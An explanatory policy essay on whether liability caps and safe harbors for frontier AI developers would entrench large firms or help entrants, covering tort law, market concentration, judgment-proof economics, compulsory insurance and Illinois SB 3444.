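# Liability caps and safe harbors in frontier AI: which developers gain

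## What caps and safe harbors do, and who competes in frontier AI

A liability cap is a legal limit on the total damages a firm must pay for one event. A safe harbor removes or weakens liability for a firm that has met stated duties. Governments have used such protections in industries where one accident could cost more than a company is willing to risk, and nuclear power is the best-known example. Lawmakers, companies and scholars now disagree about whether to extend them to frontier AI developers, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of the debate concerns safety and compensation for victims, but part of it concerns whether protection would entrench the largest developers or help smaller ones compete with them.

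### How people can sue a developer today

In the United States, the starting point is tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. It is mostly made by judges and differs from state to state. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes three ways it can apply to a frontier developer.

The broadest ground for suing a developer is negligence. Everyone owes a duty of reasonable care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract, so a person who has never used a model can still sue its developer. Suppose researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes through a hole in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. The machines' owners would have to show that the developer took too little care and that this caused their loss. A breach of a safety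 statute or of common industry practice would be strong evidence for them. Compliance helps the developer less, because courts usually treat obeying regulations as necessary but not sufficient for reasonable care, unless a legislature has decided otherwise. But a company can already offer its good practices as evidence of reasonable care, as Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*.

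Strict liability makes a firm pay even if it took all due care. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably be classed as one of these activities, but judges rarely add new ones.

Product liability covers makers of defective products. Its rules are partly strict and partly close to negligence, and the mix varies by state. Whether it covers an AI model depends on whether the model is a "product." As of May 2024, the few courts that had considered this question for software had mostly decided that software was not a product unless it was part of a physical one.

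People harmed with the help of an AI model may recover little or nothing from its developer. Someone whose bank account was emptied may never learn that the thief used an AI model, let alone which one. If a criminal misused the model in a way the developer could not have foreseen, the court may treat the crime as an "intervening cause" that frees the developer from liability. Judges sometimes limit liability simply because it would be very large. A developer may also be judgment-proof, meaning that the damages a court could award exceed its assets and insurance, so it could not pay them in full.

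There is no general statutory cap on what a frontier developer may owe for a disaster. Congress had enacted none as of early December 2026, though some states limit particular kinds of damages, such as punitive damages, in tort suits generally. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI firms and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A White House task force has urged agencies to limit "regulatory liability" for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an item on a software vendor's site.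 On its face, that phrase concerns penalties from agencies, so victims could still sue.

### Four kinds of shield

Here, "shield" means any of these protections. A hypothetical case shows how they differ. Someone uses a developer's model to write a worm, the worm does $30 billion of damage, and the victims sue. With no shield, victims who prove negligence win $30 billion and collect as much of it as the developer can pay.

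- **A cap on the amount.** The statute sets a limit of $10 billion. The developer loses the case and pays $10 billion. The other $20 billion stays with the victims, unless the statute also sets up a public fund.
- **Immunity.** The court dismisses the suit, however careless the developer was.
- **A safe harbor that defeats the claim.** The developer proves that it ran the tests and kept the security measures on a statutory list, and the claim fails, even if a jury would have wanted more care. A developer that skipped an item on the list faces the full $30 billion.
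- **A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care.** The developer offers the same proof, and the court starts from the assumption that it was careful. The victims can overturn that assumption, for instance with internal messages in which staff admit that a safeguard did not work. If they do, the developer again owes everything.

These protections help in different situations. A $10 billion cap does not help a developer facing a thousand small lawsuits, while immunity protects against suits of any size. The presumption may change less than it appears to, because victims in a negligence case already have to prove carelessness. It matters mainly if the statute also requires unusually strong evidence to overturn it.

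The duties a safe harbor requires matter just as much. Weil and Arnold object to trading away tort law for light duties such as transparency and outside verification. They argue that this would be historically unusual and that a protected company would have much less reason to take any precaution the safe harbor doesn't require. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that a legislature is entitled to make compliance a full defense, but urge caution.

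Channeling directs all liability for an accident to one party and frees the others. Lawmakers can combine it with a cap. In the worm case, the victims might sue the developer, the cloud company that ran the model and a second firm that had modified it, but a channeling rule could send every claim to the developer alone. Private contracts can partly replace such a rule, since a developer and its suppliers can agree on who reimburses whom. But as Weil and Arnold note, these contracts cannot settle the claims of people who never signed them.

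Some companies that supply AI developers also compete with them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A rule that channeled liability to the developer would protect Google from liability for Anthropic's models but make it liable for its own Gemini models.

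### Who competes in late 2026

Google, Meta and SpaceX are diversified technology companies that pay for AI partly out of other businesses. SpaceX, a rocket company, owns the AI developer SpaceXAI and raised $75 billion when it listed its shares in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A diversified company has assets that a court could reach even if its AI division earned nothing.

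The specialist laboratories earn their money mainly from AI models, and the two largest are no longer small. Anthropic took in $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.382 billion a year earlier, and made an operating loss of $567 million, according to Rijo's review of its securities filing. It had $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). At the end of June, only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash, according to Williams's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Anthropic's stock market listing on November 19 raised another $81 billion, and the company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A victim's lawyer would notice that cash, but also the roughly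 $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, that have their own claim on it.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had revenue of $10 billion in the same quarter, was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and had put off any listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The revenue figure is less reliable than Anthropic's because it comes from what the company told investors (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*) rather than from a public filing.

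The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimates how much businesses spend on models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program call another. Its report *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) gives Anthropic 55% of that spending, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, leaving 5% for all other developers, including smaller entrants.

Open-weight developers publish a model's trained parameters for anyone to download, run and alter. This group overlaps with the others, since it includes Meta, which has published its Llama models this way, and several much smaller firms. Open models account for 19% of business usage but 4% of spending, by Menlo Ventures' estimate, largely because they are cheaper. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！* (Yue, 2026), an account of the same research for a Chinese business newspaper, gives an average price of $0.13 per million tokens (the word fragments that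 models process) for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones. Chinese developers receive 89% of American businesses' spending on open models. Moonshot AI's Kimi alone accounts for 61%, DeepSeek for 15% and Zhipu's GLM for 11%, while Llama, the most popular American open model, accounts for 7%.

All of these market shares deserve some suspicion, because each investor's survey puts a company it has invested in first. Menlo Ventures, whose survey has Anthropic in the lead, is an investor in Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at large companies somewhat earlier and put OpenAI first, with about 56% of spending on models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. The surveys also differ in date and sample, which may explain some of the difference in results. In both surveys, a handful of firms take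 most of the money.

### Measuring concentration

Market concentration means how far a market's sales lie with a few firms. The simplest measure adds up the shares of the top few. The usual alternative in competition law is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which squares each firm's percentage share and adds the results, so that large firms weigh more. It runs from near zero, for a crowd of tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent:

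30² + 30² + 20² + 20² = 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600

American competition agencies generally call a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800. The following figures are based on Menlo's estimates of business API spending.

| Developer | Share in 2025 | Squared | Share in 2026 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 1,600 | 55% | 3,025 |
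| OpenAI | 27% | 729 | 31% | 961 |
| Google | 21% | 441 | 9% | 81 |
| Sum | 88% | 2,770 | 95% | 4,067 |

The firms outside the table barely affect the total. Even if one company held the whole remaining 5% in 2026, it would add only 25 points. Andreessen Horowitz's respondents expected OpenAI to take 53% in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each, for a total of 3,457 points before counting anyone else. Either way, the figure is far above 1,800, but it covers only one part of the industry. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* ties the index to shares within a "relevant market", and a market that included consumer chatbots could look quite different.

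A high index also doesn't measure how secure the leaders' positions are. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where buyers can switch between models from dozens of developers. In the median week, ten model versions took 88% of the paid revenue. Yet a typical frontier version lost half of its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer versions from other firms took about four fifths of what it lost. Turnover is probably slower elsewhere, because OpenRouter buyers switch unusually easily and the data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts. The capability that a developer carries over into its next versions also fades far more slowly than any single version, so the lead can change hands every few months among the same few firms.

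### Three meanings of "gain"

People who argue over which developers gain from a shield are often answering different questions. Suppose an incumbent, a firm already established at the frontier, has $40 billion in yearly revenue and an entrant has $100 million. Suppose also that a shield saves the incumbent $400 million a year in expected damages, insurance and legal fees, and saves the entrant $10 million.

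The incumbent gains 40 times as much in dollars, but the entrant gains more relative to its size, 10% of its revenue against 1%. Neither comparison shows whether the number or strength of rivals changes. If the $10 million decides whether investors fund the entrant for another year, the shield has kept a competitor in the market. If the entrant would have survived anyway and the incumbent spends its $400 million on computing power, the entrant may end up further behind.

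The index can rise when a firm leaves the market or when large firms take share from small ones. In the Justice Department's four-firm market, suppose one of the 20% firms closes and the other three divide its customers in proportion to their size. The shares become 37.5, 37.5 and 25, and the index rises from 2,600 to about 3,438. If nobody leaves but each large firm takes five points from a small one, the index rises to 2,900. Entrenchment concerns these changes in rivalry and means a lasting rise in the incumbents' advantage over actual or possible rivals. A firm can gain a great deal of money from a shield without any of these changes happening.

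### The two claims

One side argues that liability caps and safe harbors entrench the largest firms. A small developer's losses are already limited to what it owns, because a bankrupt company stops paying, so a high cap helps only firms rich enough to lose more than the cap. Safe harbors favor the same firms because the testing, audits and security they require cost much the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million, and the largest developers can spread that cost over billions in revenue. Once protected, these firms look safer to investors and business customers than unprotected rivals do, and that advantage grows with each round of funding. The regulated industry may also steer the rules to its own advantage, which is known as regulatory capture. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that many courts in many states may be harder for an industry to influence than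 one central agency. Replacing the judgment of juries with an official list of duties gives the biggest companies a single document to shape, and they have the staff to do it.

The other side holds that unlimited liability protects the incumbents. A company with $131 billion can survive losing a large case, but an entrant can go under from a case it would have won, because tort suits can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment and it must pay lawyers throughout. Investors and insurers know this, and insurers find it hard to price a risk that has no upper limit and no history. Business customers may ask the developer to promise to cover their losses if something goes wrong, but that promise is worth little from a firm with few assets. Open-weight developers are in an even harder position because they cannot recall a model that strangers have already downloaded, and they earn very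 little from each use. On this view, a cap turns a risk that nobody can price into one that a small firm can insure, and a clear safe harbor lets the firm know in advance what it has to do, whereas today it can learn this only from a jury after the harm has occurred.

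## How the value of a cap depends on a firm's assets

The richest firms do not always gain most from a high liability cap. Judged by assets alone, a high cap helps only rich firms. But a smaller developer's gain also depends on how much harm its models can do, what its founders lose if it goes bankrupt, and whether the law makes it buy insurance.

### The basic calculation

A person with $30,000 who causes a $100,000 accident loses $30,000, the same as if the accident had cost $30,000. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) builds a theory of liability on this observation. A firm with assets A that causes harm H pays the smaller of the two, min(H, A). If a statute caps damages at C, the firm pays the smallest of the three, min(H, A, C).

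Nobody knows in advance how large H will be, or whether there will be any harm at all. The value of a cap is therefore the difference between two averages. Let E stand for the average over everything that could happen, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

gain from the cap = E[min(H, A)] − E[min(H, A, C)]

If a firm's assets (A) are no larger than the cap (C), the cap never changes what the firm pays, so the gain is zero. If its assets are larger, the cap spares it the part of any loss between C and A. If such a firm had one more dollar, the cap would spare it that dollar too whenever the harm exceeded A, and would otherwise save it the same amount as before. The gain can therefore rise with a firm's assets but never falls, and it stops rising once the firm owns more than the worst harm it could cause.

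### Three firms and two caps

Consider three imaginary developers with assets of $1,000 billion, $100 billion and $1 billion. Every year, each has a 0.1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm and a separate 1% chance of causing $2 billion. With no cap, the two larger firms can pay for either disaster. Each expects to pay 0.1% of $50 billion plus 1% of $2 billion, or $70 million a year. Either disaster would take everything the smallest firm owns, so it expects to pay 1.1% of $1 billion, or $11 million. (These sums ignore the one-in-100,000 chance that both disasters happen in the same year.)

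A $10 billion cap cuts the larger firms' bill for the worse disaster from $50 billion to $10 billion and lowers their expected payment to $30 million. It doesn't change what the smallest firm pays. A $0.5 billion cap cuts every firm's bill for either disaster to $0.5 billion and lowers every firm's expected payment to $5.5 million.

| Firm's assets | Expected yearly payment, no cap | Saved by a $10bn cap | Saved by a $0.5bn cap | Second saving as a share of assets |
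|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000bn | $70m | $40m | $64.5m | 0.006% |
| $100bn | $70m | $40m | $64.5m | 0.065% |
| $1bn | $11m | $0 | $5.5m | 0.55% |

Bankruptcy already caps the smallest firm's payments at $1 billion. The firm can expect to cause $70 million in harm each year, of which its victims bear $59 million. The $10 billion cap gives the larger firms similar but weaker protection, also at the victims' expense.

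Much of the argument about who gains comes from people looking at different parts of this table. Someone who says that caps favor the rich is usually thinking of a cap in the billions and counting dollars. Someone who says that caps help small firms may be thinking of a low cap, or comparing the saving with the size of the firm. With the $0.5 billion cap, both are right. The larger firms save almost twelve times as much money, but the smallest firm saves over eight times as much relative to its assets as the $100 billion firm does. (A cap scaled to each firm's size would give different results again.)

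The trillion-dollar firm gains no more than the $100 billion firm under either cap. Even a high cap therefore gives a company as large as Google no advantage over a specialist laboratory that can already pay for the worst case.

### Whether smaller firms bring smaller risks

In the example, all three firms have the same chances of causing the same disasters, but a smaller developer's models may be less capable and so able to do less damage. If the $100 billion firm's model could cause at most $2 billion of harm, the $10 billion cap would save the firm nothing. A high cap is worth something only to a developer that has large assets and could cause a very large loss.

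A firm with few assets has less reason to be careful. Shavell shows that under strict liability, a firm with very low assets takes no precautions, and above that level its care rises with its assets. A small developer's model could therefore be more dangerous than an equally capable model from a rich developer.

Under negligence, by contrast, a firm that takes the care the courts require owes nothing. In Shavell's model, this gives firms a stronger incentive to be careful, so they take full care even when their assets fall somewhat short of the harm they could do. Negligence also makes a cap less valuable than the table suggests, because a developer that is confident of proving its care in court doesn't expect to pay much with or without a cap.

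Liability's effect on competition depends mainly on its cost per dollar of sales. In *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) worked out when liability favors small firms and when it favors large ones. They first assume that every unit of production carries its own accident risk and that size gives no advantage in production or safety. In that case only the smallest firms survive, because being judgment-proof lets them leave part of their accident costs to victims and charge lower prices.

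The result reverses if a large firm has no more accidents in total than a small one. The large firm then spreads the same risk over far more sales, and this advantage always outweighs what the small firm saves by going bankrupt.

In the earlier comparison, the incumbent had $40 billion in revenue and the entrant $100 million. Suppose that the incumbent has $100 billion in assets and the entrant $1 billion, and that the incumbent faces the two disasters described above. The entrant might face the same yearly chances of these disasters, or chances 400 times smaller, in proportion to its revenue. Expected liability payments would take the following shares of each firm's revenue.

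| | Incumbent | Entrant, same risk | Entrant, risk in proportion to sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.175% | 11% | 0.028% |
| $10bn cap | 0.075% | 11% | 0.028% |
| $0.5bn cap | 0.014% | 5.5% | 0.014% |

If risk is proportional to sales, the entrant starts with a cost advantage, which the $10 billion cap reduces and the $0.5 billion cap eliminates. This case best supports the view that caps hurt entrants. If both firms instead face the same risk, liability is a heavy burden for the entrant and a trivial one for the incumbent. The $10 billion cap then barely changes their relative position, while the $0.5 billion cap halves the entrant's burden.

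Frontier AI probably lies between the two. Harm from bad medical or financial advice should grow roughly with the number of users. A catastrophe may need only one criminal with access to one capable model, although a popular model also gives more criminals a chance to try. With no cap, the entrant in this example has lower liability costs than the incumbent only if it is less than about one sixtieth as likely to cause the disasters. That seems hard to achieve for a developer whose models are nearly as capable as the incumbent's.

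### Firms that made themselves small

The analysis so far assumes that a firm's assets are fixed, but owners can change them. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 in effect removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills in American waters. Van ’t Veld and colleagues describe how shipping and oil companies responded. Royal Dutch/Shell and Elf Aquitaine said that they would send less oil to the United States in ships they owned or managed. A Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil during the voyage, and bear the liability, for at least ten cents a barrel. Some shippers prepared to split their fleets into companies that owned one tanker each, so that a spill from one tanker would not expose the rest of the business to liability.

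Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. The new law can't explain all of that increase, because it came into force only near the end of the period. But the companies' statements leave little doubt that some of them changed their plans because of the law.

A firm can also pass dangerous work to someone else. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of Kepone, a pesticide, to a small company that two of its former employees owned and ran. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and both companies illegally discharged the chemical into the James River. The Environmental Protection Agency fined the small company $3.8 million but never collected, because by then the company was worth $32. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, cite this case as an example of how liability can fail.

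Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for the same behavior across the American economy. They studied hazards that cause disease long after workers are exposed, which gives a company years to move its assets or close. They measured an industry's danger by how often its workers came into contact with proven or suspected carcinogens. They then used regressions to test whether small firms had entered the more dangerous industries faster between 1967 and 1980.

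*Banking on "Green Money"* (Boyd, 1996) explains the choice of 1967 and 1980 for the comparison. Courts did not yet routinely apply strict liability in 1967, but companies expected it by 1980. According to Boyd, the results suggest that companies trying to escape liability raised the number of small American corporations by 20%. That is a large effect to infer from two dates, because much else changed in American industry between them.

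Ringleb and Wiggins thought that large companies were shedding their most hazardous work. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb later analyzed the same data and found more direct evidence of this. Van ’t Veld and colleagues offer a second, compatible explanation, which is that independent small firms may have undercut rivals that had more to lose.

Alberini and Austin tested the idea on chemical spills, using differences in when states adopted strict liability for cleaning up contaminated sites. Twenty-seven states had it in 1987 and 40 in 1995. In a 1999 draft, they found signs that firms were moving risky production to smaller companies and called the tendency widespread. The published version, Alberini and Austin (2002), is more cautious. In states with strict liability, smaller firms were associated with more pollution releases, which fits the idea that they had specialized in riskier work, but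 the number of small firms had not necessarily grown. Liability may therefore change which firms do the dangerous work without creating many new firms.

An AI company might try to limit its liability by placing its riskiest model in a subsidiary with few assets. If that worked, the company's liability would already be capped, and it would gain little from a statutory cap. It might not work, because courts can "pierce the corporate veil" and make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts. For this reason, Gormley and Matsa (2011), in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, consider subsidiaries an unlikely defense against major liability.

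### When bankruptcy costs more than the assets

Gormley and Matsa also found that many existing companies made themselves larger instead. They studied 2,209 firms between 1980 and 2006, when scientists identified 121 chemicals as carcinogens. Each discovery suddenly increased the liability of companies whose workers were already exposed to the chemical. Because no company chose the timing, this is a cleaner test than comparing two distant years.

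Within a few years, the affected companies had grown about 10% larger than similar companies that did not face the new liability. Those closest to bankruptcy, and so nearest to being judgment-proof, grew 38% to 48% more than their peers, while those at low risk of bankruptcy did not grow on average. At least half of the growth came from acquisitions, often of unrelated businesses that produced a lot of cash, which gave the buyers more assets to pay damages with.

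This is compatible with Ringleb and Wiggins, since established companies can grow while new small ones enter, but it counts against the assumption that a poor company is indifferent to any loss beyond its assets. Bankruptcy is itself expensive, and managers lose their jobs and much of their personal wealth. The managers' interests seem to have mattered a good deal. Companies under strong pressure from investors did not grow and instead paid more to shareholders, which is closer to what the theory predicts.

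That kind of pressure is weak at some AI developers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders will largely control the company indefinitely through a special class of shares. If they behave like the managers in the carcinogen study, they will spend a lot to keep the company from failing.

The formula can also count the value that a bankruptcy destroys. Suppose the $1 billion firm's research and staff would be worth another $4 billion to its founders and investors if it survived, and nothing if it failed. Its victims could not collect that value, because the staff would leave. A 1.1% yearly chance of ruin now adds $44 million to the firm's expected annual liability costs, raising them from $11 million to $55 million. The $10 billion cap still saves it nothing, because a $2 billion judgment would ruin it. The $0.5 billion cap now saves it $49.5 million a year, nearly 5% of its assets.

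A middle-sized firm can gain more from a cap than a much larger one. Take a developer with $20 billion in assets and prospects worth $80 billion that bankruptcy would destroy. The $50 billion disaster would bankrupt it without a cap, but with the $10 billion cap it could pay and survive. The cap saves it $10 million a year in expected damages and $80 million in expected losses from bankruptcy, a total of $90 million, while the trillion-dollar firm saves only $40 million. When bankruptcy has a cost of its own, the gain from a cap doesn't always rise with assets, and it can be greatest for a developer that would survive a disaster only with the cap.

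That result depends on how investors behave after the disaster. They might decide that a $100 billion company was worth rescuing and put in the missing $30 billion. The developer would then pay the full $50 billion, and the cap would be worth the same $40 million to it as to the giant.

### If the law requires insurance

Firms rarely want full liability insurance when their potential liability exceeds their assets. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 claim spends 70% of the premium on losses the victim would otherwise have borne. Similarly, if the insurer charged no margin, cover up to a $10 billion cap would cost the $1 billion developer $30 million a year. Of that, $19 million would cover harm it could otherwise avoid paying for through bankruptcy.

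A legislature can require small developers to carry insurance anyway. American law already requires operators of landfills, underground fuel tanks, offshore rigs and oil tankers to show that they have enough capital or insurance, as Boyd describes. Under such a rule, a small developer's own assets no longer limit what it pays. It must buy insurance for the full harm, or up to the cap if there is one, so a lower cap means a lower premium.

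| Insurance required | Fair yearly premium | Premium as a share of a $1bn firm's assets |
|---|---|---|
| Full cover, no cap | $70m | 7% |
| Cover up to a $10bn cap | $30m | 3% |
| Cover up to a $0.5bn cap | $5.5m | 0.55% |

The $10 billion cap was worth nothing to this firm before, but with compulsory insurance it saves the firm $40 million a year. That is as much as it saves the trillion-dollar firm, and far more relative to its assets. But if a legislature introduces the cap and the insurance requirement together, the small firm's yearly cost rises from $11 million under today's law to $30 million. The firm comes out ahead only if the cap is below $1 billion, the most it can lose today.

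In practice the premium would be higher than these figures, if insurers offered the cover at all. A rich company can often satisfy such a rule by showing that it has the money, but a poor one must pay an insurer or a bank, which adds its own costs and profit to the price. If these raised the price by half, the small firm would pay $45 million for the same protection that costs a self-insured rival $30 million in expected losses.

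Some small firms could not pay for the required cover and would have to close or never start. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, counts this as a drawback of asset and insurance requirements, even though they can improve safety. A firm that could do useful work at a reasonable risk may lack the assets the law requires. The amount of cover the legislature requires therefore matters more to an entrant than whether there is a cap.

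### Which developers could pay $20 billion

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI developers a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt. He chose $20 billion because it seemed to him the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from demand for AI insurance, although he says it did not fund the research.

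He found it extremely unlikely that the liability would bankrupt Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, each of which had assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The startups looked much weaker. He valued Imbue at about $1 billion, Mistral at $6 billion, Scale AI at $13 billion and Anthropic at $60 billion, and noted that their assets were mostly software, know-how and staff. Victims would struggle to turn these into money, and California's ban on non-compete clauses lets employees leave for competitors. He thought Anthropic might avoid bankruptcy by raising more capital.

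OpenAI was worth $300 billion on his figures but was losing billions a year, and he could not tell whether its investors would rescue it or rush to sell. xAI, at $80 billion, seemed safer because Elon Musk, the world's richest man, backed it.

These estimates date from the first half of 2025 and are now badly out of date for the leading startups. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). After its listing in November, it was worth about $1.75 trillion, roughly 29 times Trout's figure. It could pay $20 billion from its $131 billion in cash and have about 85% of that cash left.

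Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, but *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had a net loss of $80.7 billion. Mowshowitz explains that the loss was an accounting effect. As Anthropic's shares became more valuable, so did notes that investors could exchange for them, and the company had to record the increase as a loss.

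Anthropic's spending commitments are a more serious concern. Williams calculates that it needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup them. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, a rate of less than $70 billion a year. A disaster large enough to produce a $20 billion judgment could also drive away customers while the company still owed its computing bills. A company that looks able to pay today might therefore be judgment-proof by the time a court ruled.

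OpenAI's reported valuation is now about four times the figure Trout used, but its ability to pay is harder to judge without published accounts. Musk's AI business now also has SpaceX's backing. Trout's conclusion probably still holds for the smallest developers. Even at three times his estimate, Mistral would be worth less than $20 billion, and victims could collect only part of that.

In late 2026, the developers that hold most of the market are rich enough to benefit from a cap of $10 billion or $20 billion. When Trout wrote, he could still list Anthropic among the startups that a liability of that size would plausibly bankrupt.

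Trout doubts that a lack of assets is what most distorts developers' decisions about safety, a conclusion that surprised him because he had earlier argued the opposite. He points out that the standard theory includes only the money a firm has now, not its future profits or anything else its leaders want. He suspects that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would behave much differently if his company had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents.

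The amounts in the three-firm example give some support to his doubt. A saving of $40 million a year is about 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. If the disasters were ten times as likely, the saving would be $400 million, still only about 0.6% of revenue, before subtracting what the developer had to spend to qualify for the cap.

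## Safe harbors that must be earned through compliance

Developers have to earn a safe harbor, unlike a cap, and much of the cost is the same for a small firm as for a large one. Safe harbors therefore tend to favor incumbents when qualifying is expensive. Some bills that lawmakers have debated made qualifying cheap but shut out small developers in other ways.

### The price of qualifying

A firm has reason to qualify for a safe harbor if the liability it would avoid exceeds the cost of compliance. In the earlier example, each of three imaginary developers might cause two disasters. Suppose a legislature offers full immunity to any developer that passes certain tests and audits, which cost $20 million a year.

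| Firm's assets | Yearly liability cost without immunity | Cost of qualifying | Yearly gain from qualifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000bn | $70m | $20m | $50m |
| $100bn | $70m | $20m | $50m |
| $1bn | $11m | $20m | −$9m |

The two larger firms qualify and the smallest does not. Any firm with less than about $1.8 billion in assets would also stay out, because a 1.1% yearly chance of losing everything would amount to an expected loss of less than $20 million a year.

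This raises the entrant's costs relative to its rivals', but not by much. If, as before, the $100 billion firm has $40 billion in revenue and the $1 billion firm has $100 million, immunity cuts the larger firm's costs from 0.175% of revenue to 0.05%, while the smaller firm's stay at 11%. The gap grows by an eighth of a percentage point, which is probably too little to stop an entrant that could otherwise compete.

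The harm to the entrant is much greater if customers insist on certification. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes legal protection for developers that private bodies certify. Ball expects certification to matter to a developer's reputation, especially with corporate customers in regulated industries. An entrant that wanted those customers would have to pay the $20 million, or 20% of its revenue.

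A cheap safe harbor has the opposite effect. If qualifying cost $2 million, all three firms would do it, and the entrant's costs would fall from 11% of revenue to 2%. The incumbent would save only 0.17% of its revenue.

Even when compliance costs $20 million a year, a small firm may want protection if bankruptcy would destroy value beyond its assets. In the earlier example, counting that loss raised the $1 billion firm's expected costs to $55 million a year, so immunity would leave it $35 million a year better off after compliance costs. Qualifying costs even less for a developer that already runs the required tests for other reasons, because it pays only for what it must add.

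Weaker protection attracts fewer firms of any size. Suppose certification brings only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which cuts expected payments by a quarter. The larger firms would save $17.5 million, and none of the three would pay $20 million for certification. Ball accepts that some companies might decline to join if they got only a presumption.

### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. The bill would have freed frontier developers from liability for "critical harms." A critical harm had to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. It also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person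 did it.

The bill probably would not have covered the $30 billion worm from the opening section, because a person used the model to write it. If an AI agent had written and released the same worm on its own, the developer could have claimed immunity.

The minimum size of the harm has the strange result that 90 people injured by a careless developer's model could sue for negligence, but 110 people injured in one of the listed ways could not. The minimum also limits the bill's value to a startup, because the bill offered no protection against a $50 million judgment, which could close a small company.

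To qualify, a developer had to avoid causing the harm intentionally or recklessly, and it had to publish two documents. The first was a safety and security protocol that summarized how the developer tested for critical harms, what results would make it act, and how it protected unreleased models from theft. The second was a transparency report on the test results, due when the developer released the model.

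The developer had to follow its own protocol before release, but the bill set no limit on how risky a model could be. Nobody had to check either document. The protocol had to explain "whether and how" the developer would use outside assessors, so a developer could meet that requirement by saying it would use none.

A developer could also skip both documents for a new model if it foresaw no material difference from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. If it already had a similar protocol, it could qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose AI or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. It could also qualify by complying with another state's similar law. California already required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, so the biggest companies could have qualified at almost no extra cost.

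Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) that the bill set the bar "very low." She explained that the law usually holds companies that do highly dangerous things responsible whatever their state of mind, and that it would be very hard to prove a developer had caused such a disaster intentionally. Gabriel Weil, of Touro University, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible."

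Because publishing two documents is cheap, the fixed-cost argument hardly applies to SB 3444. What kept small developers out was its definition of a frontier model, which required more than 10^26 operations of training computation or more than $100 million in computing costs. The relation between the two thresholds depends on the price of chips. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour:

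10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

69 million × $2 = about $139 million

At that price, a developer reaches the $100 million threshold before it reaches 10^26 operations. If the price halves, 10^26 operations cost about $69 million, so a developer that spends that much qualifies under the operations threshold. Ball objects to fixed thresholds in regulation because, as prices fall, they come to cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. In an optional safe harbor, falling prices help smaller firms by making them eligible for the protection.

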